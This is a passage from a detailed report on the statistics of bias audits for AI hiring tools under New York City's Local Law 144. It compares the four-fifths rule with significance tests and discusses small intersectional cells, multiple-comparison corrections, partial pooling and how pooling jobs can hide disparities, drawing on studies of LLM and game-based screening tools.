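| True selection rates | Applicants per group | Ratio alone | z-test alone | Both required |
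|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50 | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% and 40% | 50 | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% and 40% | 1,000 | 50% | over 99% | 50% |
| 6% and 3% | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 97% and 90% | 1,000 | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 60% and 57% | 1,000 | under 1% | 27% | under 1% |
| 50% and 49% | 100,000 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

With 50 applicants per group, the ratio alone detects the ten-point disparity almost three times as often as the z-test, but it also produces more than four times as many false alarms. It flags the unfair tool only about twice as often as the fair one, so a flag from the ratio is weak evidence at this sample size.

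With 1,000 per group, the test is clearly better at finding the disparities between 50% and 40% and between 97% and 90%. Its weakness appears in the last row, where it almost always flags a one-percentage-point gap. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models with thousands of applicants, used the ratio as its main measure for this reason. Whether a one-point gap is trivial is partly a matter of judgement, though, since it means 1,000 fewer women advance if 100,000 apply.

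Requiring both conditions removes most false alarms and most trivial flags. Peresie (2009), in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, recommended that courts do this, arguing that the significance test shows the practice probably caused the disparity and the ratio shows the disparity is large enough to matter. She also worried that judges who can choose between two tests with opposite results may choose whichever supports their preferred outcome. The combined rule is now common in research too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), for instance, counts a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96.

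An auditor who flags a tool only when it fails both the four-fifths rule and a significance test will miss any disparity that either one misses. In small groups, the combined rule can miss real disparities because the significance test has low power. In large groups, it can still pass a tool that rejects one group more than three times as often as another. The four-fifths rule is a poor measure of whether that tool's disparity is large enough to matter.

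The First Circuit declined to require a disparity to be any minimum size. It acknowledged that statistical significance alone can mislead, since a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips differs significantly from a fair one, and that very small impacts are less likely to reflect hidden intent. But it knew of no generally accepted way to measure whether a disparity is large enough. It also thought that the seriousness of the consequence should count as well as the percentage, since being fired as a drug user is worse than failing one part of a promotion test.

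The court also expected the later stages of a lawsuit, when the employer can justify the practice, to weed out trivial claims. An audit has no such stages, so if an auditor relied on the z-test alone for a tool with 100,000 applicants per group, no later step would distinguish a one-point gap from a ten-point one. The auditor would also have to report the size of the gap.

Another option is to keep the ratio and raise the threshold. Jaikes and Rodriguez, in *Increasing the Adverse Impact Threshold to Provide Relief To Potential Plaintiffs*, simulated pools of 10 to 60 applicants with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, and concluded that the higher threshold would help plaintiffs but cause more false alarms. For a fair tool that advances half its applicants, with 50 applicants in each group, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would increase the false-alarm rate from 26% to about 60%. The tool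 that advances 97% of men and 90% of women would still pass at 0.90.

### Raghavan and Kim's critique

Raghavan and Kim (2024) make the most detailed argument against using the rule on algorithms in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They argue that software developers have mistaken an enforcement agency's rule of thumb for a legal standard. They also call the rule a crude measure that flags some practices that may not deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) repeats the legal mistake by calling the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States.

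Raghavan and Kim's main example compares the last two rows of the table of selection and rejection rates. An employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the impact-ratio test, while one who hires 90% and 73% passes. For every 1,000 applicants from each group, the first employer hires five fewer Black applicants than white applicants, and the second hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim see no obvious reason to examine the first employer sooner, though they do not say that the second is necessarily worse, since that depends on the job and the procedure.

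The calculations support both points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the ratio flags the first employer about 63% of the time, but it would also flag a fair employer who hires 2% of everyone about 47% of the time. It would flag the second employer only about 26% of the time, although the z-test would almost always detect that disparity. The over-inclusiveness comes mostly from small numbers, so more data or a significance test can reduce it. The under-inclusiveness at high selection rates is built into the ratio, and more data makes it worse.

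Raghavan and Kim also criticise significance tests, partly because the tests' power depends on the selection rate too. By the formula above, detecting a gap between 0.1% and 5.1% takes roughly a tenth as many applicants as detecting one between 50% and 55%.

Impact ratios and significance tests can miss real disparities when developers use them as targets. Some developers test a model, remove the data that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Repeated testing makes it easier to pass by chance. If three successive versions each had a true ratio of 0.80, and the developer tested each on a fresh sample, at least one would meet a 0.80 threshold about 88% of the time. A company that expects a significance test also has a reason to use a small dataset. If the true selection rates were 50% and 40%, the chance that the test would detect the difference falls from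 over 99% with 1,000 applicants per group to 18% with 50.

### The rule as a first filter

Defenders of the rule can reply that the agencies meant it to direct their attention, not to settle whether an employer discriminates. The First Circuit criticized the rule but accepted that it may help agencies decide where to look and help employers who don't want to run a fuller analysis. Raghavan and Kim themselves defend comparing selection rates as a reasonable "first cut" in litigation, provided courts don't apply the comparisons mechanically. They point out that these comparisons don't use performance records, so biased performance reviews cannot distort them.

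False alarms are acceptable in a first filter if the next step takes little effort, but the filter shouldn't miss many serious cases, because nobody will look at those again. By that standard, the ratio works fairly well as a first filter for small groups and selective tools. When the true selection rates are 50% and 35% and 50 people from each group apply, the ratio flags the disparity about 71% of the time and the z-test about 34%. An agency that responds to a flag by asking for another year of data loses little if the tool turns out to be fair.

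The defence is much weaker for tools that advance most applicants, where the rule can miss large disparities at any sample size. The rule may also miss differences that researchers can detect with other methods. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives LLM agents matched profiles under different names, reports statistically significant differences in four of 34 comparisons after correction for multiple testing, but only one of the 34 had an impact ratio below 0.80.

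An agency could remove the rule's largest blind spot and keep most of its convenience by also calculating the percentage-point gap in selection rates and the ratio of rejection rates. Both require only the applicant and selection counts an auditor already has. If a tool advances 97% of men and 90% of women, the gap is seven points, and women are rejected at more than three times the rate of men.

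## Why small intersectional groups defeat the ratio

Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 intersectional cells, and a New York City audit normally reports an impact ratio for each. In most applicant pools, several of those cells contain only a few people. Chance can move a small cell's ratio far from its true value, so the lowest of the 14 ratios will often look bad even if the tool is equally likely to advance applicants from every cell.

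### How quickly the cells shrink

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the 2020 census shares of New York City's population by race and sex. If 1,000 people applied for jobs in the same proportions, the cells would have roughly these sizes:

| Category | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 158 | 151 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 148 | 135 |
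| Black or African American | 110 | 92 |
| Asian | 82 | 74 |
| Two or more races | 18 | 16 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 1 | 1 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Another 14 people would belong to "some other race", a census category that the city's audits don't use. Real applicants won't match the population exactly, but most pools will have a few large cells and several tiny ones. Here six of the 14 cells have fewer than 20 people. If an employer had only 200 applicants, even the largest cell would have about 32 people.

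Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divided 5,000 hospital patients by sex, four age bands and four racial categories. The data included 2,689 women. Of those, 620 were over 80, and only six of the women over 80 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 people.

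DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023) has the same problem. It covers about 11,000 applicants for internships and graduate jobs who took an "adaptability" assessment sold by HireVue. Four of the 14 cells are blank. The only ratio below 0.80 is 0.79, for the smallest cell with any data, 63 women of two or more races. Cells of the same size and group had ratios of 0.95 and 0.96 on two other HireVue assessments, for communication and dependability. The assessments measure different traits, so the difference could be real, but chance alone typically moves the ratio of a cell that size by about 9%.

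### One cell of 20 applicants

Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 50% for a reference group of 500 people and 35% for a cell of 20 applicants. The cell's true ratio is then 0.70, and on average seven of its members will advance. The four-fifths rule flags the cell if seven or fewer advance, or if eight advance and the reference group's audited rate is slightly above 50%. The chance of a flag is about 68% by exact binomial calculation.

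If the cell's true rate is 50%, the same as the reference group's, the rule still flags the cell about 19% of the time. In another 14% of audits, the cell's observed rate is so high by chance that the rule flags the reference group. If one cell in ten has a true ratio of 0.70 and the other nine have no disparity, about 70% of the flags against such cells would be false alarms.

The z-test raises fewer false alarms but misses most real disparities of this size. If 250 of the 500 people in the reference group advance, the gap is significant only when five or fewer of the 20 people in the smaller group advance. The test would therefore detect a true ratio of 0.70 in only about 25% of audits.

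To find how many applicants the cell needs for 80% power, set the true gap equal to 2.80 standard errors, as before, but hold the reference group at its actual size, n₁:

n₂ = p₂(1 − p₂) / [ ((p₁ − p₂)/2.80)² − p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ]

For true rates of 50% and 35% and a reference group of 500, this gives 0.2275 / (0.00287 − 0.0005), or about 96 applicants. Pooling the rates for the z-test raises the answer to just over 100. A bigger reference group would help little, since even with an unlimited one, the smaller group would still need about 80 applicants.

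If applicants matched New York's population shares, it would take about 5,500 of them to get 100 women of two or more races, and about 90,000 to get 100 Native American or Alaska Native women.

### Exact tests and the mid-P correction

The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly when very few people are selected or rejected. The usual alternative is Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation. According to the manual for StatsDirect, a statistics package, the test covers every possible table with the same row and column totals. In an audit, those totals are the size of each group and the number of people selected overall. The test calculates the probability of each split of the selections if group membership made no difference, then adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one.

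In Follett and Welch's promotion example, the z-test gives a probability of 4.6% and Fisher's test gives 7.8%, so the gap is significant at the 5% level only under the z-test. If the firm had promoted five Black and 45 white employees instead of six and 44, Fisher's test would give 2.3%. No split of the 50 promotions gives a value between 2.3% and 7.8%, so Fisher's test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm only 2.3% of the time, which reduces its power to detect real gaps.

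The mid-P version of Fisher's test partly compensates for this by counting only half the probability of results exactly as likely as the observed one. In the same example it gives a p-value of 5.1%, just short of significance.

Collins and Morris compared several such tests on simulated hiring data with small samples. They found the z-test worked reasonably well except when samples were extremely small. They advised against Fisher's test because its false-alarm rate was well below 5% and its power was substantially lower than the z-test's.

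In *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, Biddle and Morris (2011) found that the mid-P version outperformed the ordinary exact test under a wide range of conditions typical of hiring. It also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though sometimes with slightly less power. An auditor with a group of 20 applicants should probably use it, but no test can make up for having 20 applicants instead of 100.

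### The lowest of 14 ratios

Readers of an audit usually look for the lowest ratio in the table. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 50% in all 14 cells and each cell has 100 applicants. The audited rates will have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Among 14 draws from a normal curve, the highest is on average 1.70 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is 1.70 below it. The highest audited rate should therefore be about 58.5% and the lowest about 41.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.71.

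An exact binomial calculation confirms this figure. The median lowest ratio is 0.71, and at least one cell's ratio falls below 0.80 in about 95% of audits. The lowest ratio is below 0.62 in about 6% of audits, even though the tool has no disparity. With 500 applicants per cell, the lowest ratio is typically about 0.86 and falls below 0.80 in about 3% of audits. With 20 per cell, it is typically about 0.45.

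An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem if the auditor chooses which two cells to compare after seeing the results. With 100 applicants per cell and equal true selection rates, a z-test comparing the highest cell with the lowest would be significant in about 80% of audits.

An early draft of *AgentFairBench* made a version of this mistake. It compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the typical difference between two runs of the same model, found that the spread was about 2.4 times as large, and concluded that the disparity was substantial. The paper later proved that six groups with no real differences would have a spread 2.25 times as large as a two-run difference, because the highest and lowest of six draws lie further apart than two draws do. For 14 groups, the same formula gives about 3.0.

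Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the problem affects all six summary measures they examined, including the ratio and the difference between the best and worst groups. In simulations that divided about 5,000 people into five to 150 groups, every measure overstated the true disparity. A tool could therefore look more biased by language than by age just because the data contained more languages than age groups.

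Their remedy is to measure the variance of the rates across groups and subtract the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance of the groups' rates

In the example with 100 applicants per cell, the average sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.0025. The observed variance would also be about 0.0025, so the corrected variance would be close to zero. Lum and colleagues applied a version of the correction to an income-prediction model. A racial disparity in one accuracy measure had seemed certain, but the corrected estimate was compatible with no disparity. However, a variance is harder to interpret than a ratio, and it doesn't show which group is worse off.

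### How much of an LLM's low ratio comes from having 14 cells

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs, all since superseded, on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The models scored résumés with names and other personal details removed, and the researchers then calculated scoring rates for each group. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest impact ratio was 0.773 across racial groups and 0.616 across intersectional groups.

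All four researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and the data came from the company's own bias audit. The study also tested Eightfold's product, Match Score, whose lowest ratios were 0.957 by race and 0.906 by cell, better than those of any LLM it tested. Eightfold's obvious interest in the result doesn't invalidate the numbers, but the paper doesn't give the number of people in each cell, which outsiders would need to check how reliable the ratios are.

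Chance probably explains only part of Gemini's drop. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over seven racial categories, and every category had a true rate of 50%, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.93. If the same people were spread evenly over 14 cells, it would be about 0.88. Doubling the number of groups would therefore lower the ratio by about 0.05, compared with the observed drop of 0.16. Chance would matter more if the cells were uneven, but how much more depends on the missing counts.

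The intersectional ratio also combines two gaps that the other tables show separately. Gemini's ratios were 0.773 for race and 0.851 for sex. If the lower-scoring sex had the same relative disadvantage in every racial category, the lowest cell's ratio would be 0.773 × 0.851, or about 0.66. The next table shows the same calculation for all nine LLMs.

| Model | Ratio by sex | Lowest by race | Product of the two | Lowest reported by cell |
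|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.627 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.600 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.692 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.629 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.639 | 0.673 |
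| Deepseek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.688 | 0.620 |

The reported ratio is below the product for four models and above it for five, and the differences roughly cancel out. So most of Gemini's drop, from 0.77 to 0.66, is expected from combining its sex gap with its race gap. The remaining 0.04 is within the paper's margin of error, which is about 0.08 for a ratio this low. People in the group with the lowest selection rate would still face both disadvantages, but there is no sign in the figures that the models penalise particular combinations of race and sex beyond that.

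Small cells vary a lot by chance, so the large variation in the LLMs' scoring rates between groups can't alone rule out noise, although Anzenberg and colleagues argue that it does. Their confidence intervals are better evidence. For Deepseek R1, the lowest intersectional ratio is 0.620 ± 0.084. That interval doesn't account for the researchers having picked the most extreme of 91 possible pairs of cells. Widening it to allow for all 91 pairs still leaves an upper limit of about 0.79, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole disparity.

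The seven racial categories and the 14 cells also don't cover quite the same people. GPT-4o's scoring rate was 59.3% for Native American candidates overall, but 64.4% for the women and 61.2% for the men. The overall rate can be lower than both only if the 14 cells leave out some candidates, presumably those who gave their race but not their sex.

### Whom the 2% exclusion leaves out

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that New York's option to exclude categories below 2% of the data comes from the city's implementing rules, not the law itself. The city could presumably change it without new legislation.

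If the applicant pool matched the city's population, six of the 14 cells would fall below 2%: the male and female cells for Native American or Alaska Native applicants, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, and applicants of two or more races. People of two or more races make up about 3.4% of the city, so they would stay in the audit as a single racial category and drop out only when the auditor divided them by sex. The exclusion therefore weakens the intersectional table most.

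Whether a group drops out of the ratio calculation also depends on where the applicants live. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that American Indians and Alaska Natives are around 3% of the US population but around 22% of Alaska's. One employer's audit of a nationwide tool could therefore report a ratio for them while another employer's audit of the same tool does not.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, want the city to abolish the exclusion, arguing that it removes some of the people the law is meant to protect. They overstate the point when they write that the law "systematically excludes" these groups, because exclusion is optional and the auditor must still publish each group's size and selection rate. A reader could calculate the missing ratio from those rates with one division. Abolishing the exclusion would also bring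 back ratios based on one or two people, which would mean very little.

The 2% threshold is a share of the pool, so the number of people needed to meet it depends on the pool's size. A cell of four people meets it in a pool of 200, but a cell of 1,900 falls short in a pool of 100,000, even though 1,900 people are enough for an auditor to detect a gap of three or four percentage points. A minimum count would work better.

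Auditors can add conditions of their own. DCI Consulting Group included only groups that made up at least 2% of an employer's sample and had at least three members above the score threshold and three below it. If a tool rejected everyone in a group, the group would have no members above the threshold and would be excluded however large it was, so the rule could hide the most extreme disparity possible. DCI also applied its conditions separately to each employer's use of the tool before combining the results. Its adaptability table by race includes 300 applicants of two or more races, but the intersectional table includes only 162. A table by race for another assessment covers more than 28,000 applicants and shows zero Native American or Alaska Native applicants, almost certainly because the group never met the conditions.

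Excluding a group can also change whether a tool appears to pass. In the Eightfold study, GPT-4o's lowest ratios by race and by intersectional cell were for Native American candidates. Without them, its lowest intersectional ratio would be 0.814, for Black men, and none of its ratios in the study's tables would be below 0.80.

### Merging categories

An auditor can enlarge small cells by combining them. Holistic AI, a company that sells auditing software, describes putting Native American and Native Hawaiian applicants into a single "Other" category. It warns that this category may still be too small and that combining the groups makes bias against one of them harder to find. With New York's population shares, all four cells together would contain only about 26 people out of 10,000. And if a tool advanced 35% of one group and 65% of another group of the same size, the merged rate would be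 50%, which would hide the difference between them.

If the tool hasn't changed, data for the same group from several years can be merged, which keeps the group intact. Holistic AI also suggests keeping small groups separate and marking their ratios with an asterisk. When a group is too small for any statistics, *Identities are not Interchangeable* suggests adding qualitative evidence, which in hiring could mean asking rejected applicants about their experience or reading the explanations the tool generated for rejecting them.

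Some fairness measures avoid the problem by giving small groups less weight. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* discusses one that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 15 percentage points would count as 0.3 points for a group making up 2% of applicants. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects to this kind of solution on moral grounds, because it lowers the standard of fairness for small groups to make the statistics easier. The paper also rejects measures that simply aggregate the groups' observed rates, since those rates become meaningless as the groups get smaller.

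### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor compares each of 13 cells with a reference group at the 5% level, a fair tool has far more than a 5% chance of failing at least one test. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Handbook of Biological Statistics describes how to use it with Fisher's exact test. For example, comparing every pair among four groups takes six tests, so the threshold for each is 5% divided by six, or about 0.8%.

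For 13 comparisons, the significance threshold for each one is about 0.4%, so z must be beyond ±2.89 instead of ±1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it makes small cells even harder to audit. For the cell of 20 applicants with a true ratio of 0.70, power falls from about 25% to about 5%. Reaching 80% power would take a little over 200 applicants in the cell instead of about 100.

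Correcting for 13 comparisons is enough only if the auditor chose the reference group in advance. New York's rules use the highest-scoring group as the denominator, so any of the 91 possible pairs could have the lowest ratio. After correcting for all 91, a difference would need a z-score beyond about 3.46 to be statistically significant.

DCI Consulting Group partly avoided the problem by choosing a reference group that had both a high selection rate and enough data across employers. Some ratios in its tables are therefore above 1.00. For an assessment of agreeableness, it used Black women as the reference group. Their selection rate was 62%, while the rate for Asian women was 76%. No cell in that table has a ratio below 0.80. If DCI had divided the published rates by the Asian women's rate, Black men would have had a ratio of about 0.78 and women of two or more races about 0.76. A larger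 reference group makes the ratios more stable, but the choice of group can also change which cells fall below 0.80.

### Intervals in place of pass marks

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a ratio is without classifying it as a pass or a failure. Suppose seven of the 20 applicants in the small cell advance, along with 250 of the 500 in the reference group. The observed ratio is 0.70, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.28, so the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage and a moderate advantage. If 35 of 100 advanced instead, the interval would narrow to about 0.53 to 0.93, which excludes equality but not a true ratio above 0.80.

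*Same Model, Different People* (2026) offers some evidence that intervals identify fragile results. It repeated fairness audits while changing the numerical settings used to run each model, and checked whether gaps between groups stayed on the same side of a 0.05 pass mark. Six of the 17 results whose interval contained the pass mark switched sides, and none of the other 43 did. Most of the switches came from simple models that predict from tables of data. For the one language model in that comparison, one of the three results whose interval contained the pass mark switched sides, and none of the other 17 did.

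The standard interval formula is unreliable for tiny cells, however, and fails if nobody in the cell advances. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses it only when each group has at least 30 selections and 30 rejections. For smaller groups, it uses a Bayesian calculation that combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely rates and simulates many plausible values of the gap. It flags the tool if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero. In tests on criminal-justice records, a fixed pass mark flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random divisions of the data, while the interval method gave the same result every time.

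An interval around the impact ratio often leaves it unclear whether a disparity exists. An employer could truthfully report that the data do not establish a disparity, even if the reason is that only 20 people applied.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians can get more out of a small cell by estimating its rate partly from the other cells. They call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it moves each cell's estimate towards an average. In a simple version, which *MESD* (2026) uses to compare the stability of AI explanations across groups, the estimate is:

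estimated rate = w × (cell's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, and λ sets how strongly the estimate moves towards the average. One way to choose λ is to divide the variance of a single applicant's outcome by the variance of the true rates across cells. If the average selection rate is 50%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.25. If the true rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points, their variance is 0.0025 and λ is 100.

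For a cell of 20 with an observed rate of 35%, w is 20/120, or one-sixth. The estimated rate is therefore 47.5%, which raises the impact ratio against a reference group at 50% from 0.70 to 0.95. The result depends on the size of the cell and the assumed spread of the true rates, as the next table shows.

| Applicants in the cell | Observed ratio | Pooled ratio, 5-point spread | Pooled ratio, 10-point spread |
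|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

If the cell's true rate is 47%, close to the average, pooling with the five-point spread reduces the typical error from about 11 percentage points to about three. But if the true rate is 35%, pooling raises the typical error from about 11 points to about 13, and nearly all of that error is in the direction that hides the disparity. Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for the cells that differ most from the rest.

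*SureMap* (2024) describes the extreme case of pooling, in which every group's estimate is the overall average. That estimate is biased unless all the groups are equal, but it can still perform well when data are scarce because it varies little from sample to sample. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational test scores, found that strong pooling increased the error for very small groups when they differed from the group whose data supplemented theirs.

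A better approach is to borrow information mainly from similar cells. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression in which each cell's rate depends on its sex, age band and race, plus an adjustment for that particular cell, which shrinks when the data don't support it. In hiring, the estimate for women of two or more races would draw on data from other women and from men of two or more races, but could still differ from both given enough evidence.

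They tested the method on repeated samples of 5,000 from a much larger set of hospital records, so they could compare each estimate with the full data. Their regression and two older forms of shrinkage were substantially more accurate than the usual group-by-group rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and about as reliable. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) likewise found that combining direct and regression estimates was consistently more precise than using either alone, and that the combined estimates matched the direct ones for large groups.

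The same regression can test whether a cell's disadvantage is larger than its race and sex gaps would predict, which the Eightfold figures do not show. A negative result may only mean that the sample is too small. When Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in one error rate, they concluded that their samples were too small to establish whether the model performed equally well for everyone.

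The city's required calculation doesn't include pooling or regression, but an auditor could add a pooled estimate to the published table. The raw counts should stay beside it, because an employer could make its ratio look better by assuming a smaller spread.

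## What pooled jobs, missing demographic data and median scores hide

An auditor who needs larger groups can combine data from several jobs, and New York City allows this even across employers. Larger groups reduce chance variation, but the combined ratio can be close to 1 even when selection rates differ widely between groups in every job. A ratio can also be misleading when many applicants haven't given their race or sex, or when the employer's cut-off is far from the median score that auditors use instead.

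### How pooling cancels disparities

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 200 applicants of each race for each job, the results might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
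| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 (white) |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job's gap is about four standard errors wide, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The pooled table shows no gap, and adding more applicants in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

Pooling can also hide disparities that disadvantage the same group in every job. In the next example, the tool advances Black applicants at a lower rate in both jobs, but most of them apply for the job that is easier to get.

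| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient cut-off | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Strict cut-off | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Pooling jobs can create a disparity as easily as hide one, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a tool advances 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 300 of 400 white applicants apply for the first job and 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 50% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.60, although neither job has any disparity.

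### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* shows how much pooling can hide in real data. The researchers obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and supplied the data, but could not veto the findings.

Pymetrics screens applicants with 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, not with an LLM. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the tool recommends those who score above 0.5, about 58% of applicants at the average position. The arithmetic of pooling is the same for LLM tools, but the disparities may differ in size.

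The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test. They included a position only if at least 30 applicants, across all groups, had reported their race. A position with 26 white applicants and four Black applicants would therefore qualify, although the z-test has very little power with a group that small.

Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce gaps at least as large) from smallest to largest, and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 5% × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. If 82 of 772 tests qualified, the cut-off would be 5% × 82/772, or about 0.5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction would set it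 at 0.006%, but Benjamini–Hochberg is designed only to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%, or about four in 82.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 |
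| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 |

All the pooled ratios are comfortably above 0.80. Yet 10.6% of the positions tested showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. (Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.)

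Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although eight of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact on them. Only architecture and engineering jobs had ratios below 0.80, and these were for Black and Asian applicants.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 82 flags for Black applicants that remained after the correction. The test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, which may make false alarms more common than the correction assumes. But that problem would also affect the results for Hispanic applicants, who were slightly scarcer in the data and whom the researchers tested in the same way. The correction removed 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants but only 54 of the 136 for Black applicants.

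The researchers estimate that another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have succeeded if, in the flagged positions, they had been recommended at the best-performing group's rate. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because chance affects which positions are flagged and which group has the highest rate.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* does not establish that the tool broke the law or chose worse candidates. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. But the findings undermine the assurance that pooled audits seemed to give. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the vendor's published aggregate audits had shown no measurable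 bias, and that she had expected its algorithms to be a model of best practice.

Even separate audits of every position would not show whether the tool rejects the same people everywhere they apply, because each impact ratio covers only one position. Among people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than the researchers would expect if its decisions for each position were independent.

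### Testing positions separately or together

The Uniform Guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, and the researchers call a purely pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of them. They recommend that auditors test each position, which prevents masking but brings back the problem of small samples.

Suppose an employer uses a tool for 20 jobs, each with 50 applicants from each of two groups, and the true selection rates are 50% and 40% in every job. A z-test on the pooled data would detect the gap over 99% of the time. A test on any one job would detect it only 18% of the time, so an auditor testing each job separately would typically find a problem in three or four of the 20. If the two groups' true selection rates were equal in every job, at least one job would still fail the test in about 70% of audits. Correcting for 20 tests would prevent most of those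 false alarms but make real gaps even harder to detect.

Sample size also seems to have affected the pymetrics results. On average, the 82 flagged positions each had about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other 690 had at most about 170. Disparities may have been worse in positions with more applicants, but a test is also more likely to detect disparities there. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total, partly because they could not test positions where too few applicants reported their race.

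The Mantel–Haenszel test offers a partial solution. For each job, the auditor calculates how many members of a group would advance if everyone in that job had the same chance, then adds up the differences across jobs:

z = Σ(observed − expected) / √Σ(variance)

The variance measures how much each job's count would vary by chance. In the example with a lenient and a strict cut-off, 195 Black applicants would advance in the first job and 35 in the second if chances were equal. The actual numbers are 180 and 20, so the total shortfall is 30 and z is −5.1. The test shows a large disparity in the same data that gave a pooled ratio of 1.00.

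It fails in the warehouse and finance example, however, because a surplus of 20 in one job cancels a shortfall of 20 in the other. An auditor would need to report the combined test and also check whether the gaps differ between jobs by more than chance would explain. Both steps require records of which job each person applied for.

### What 116 published audits contain

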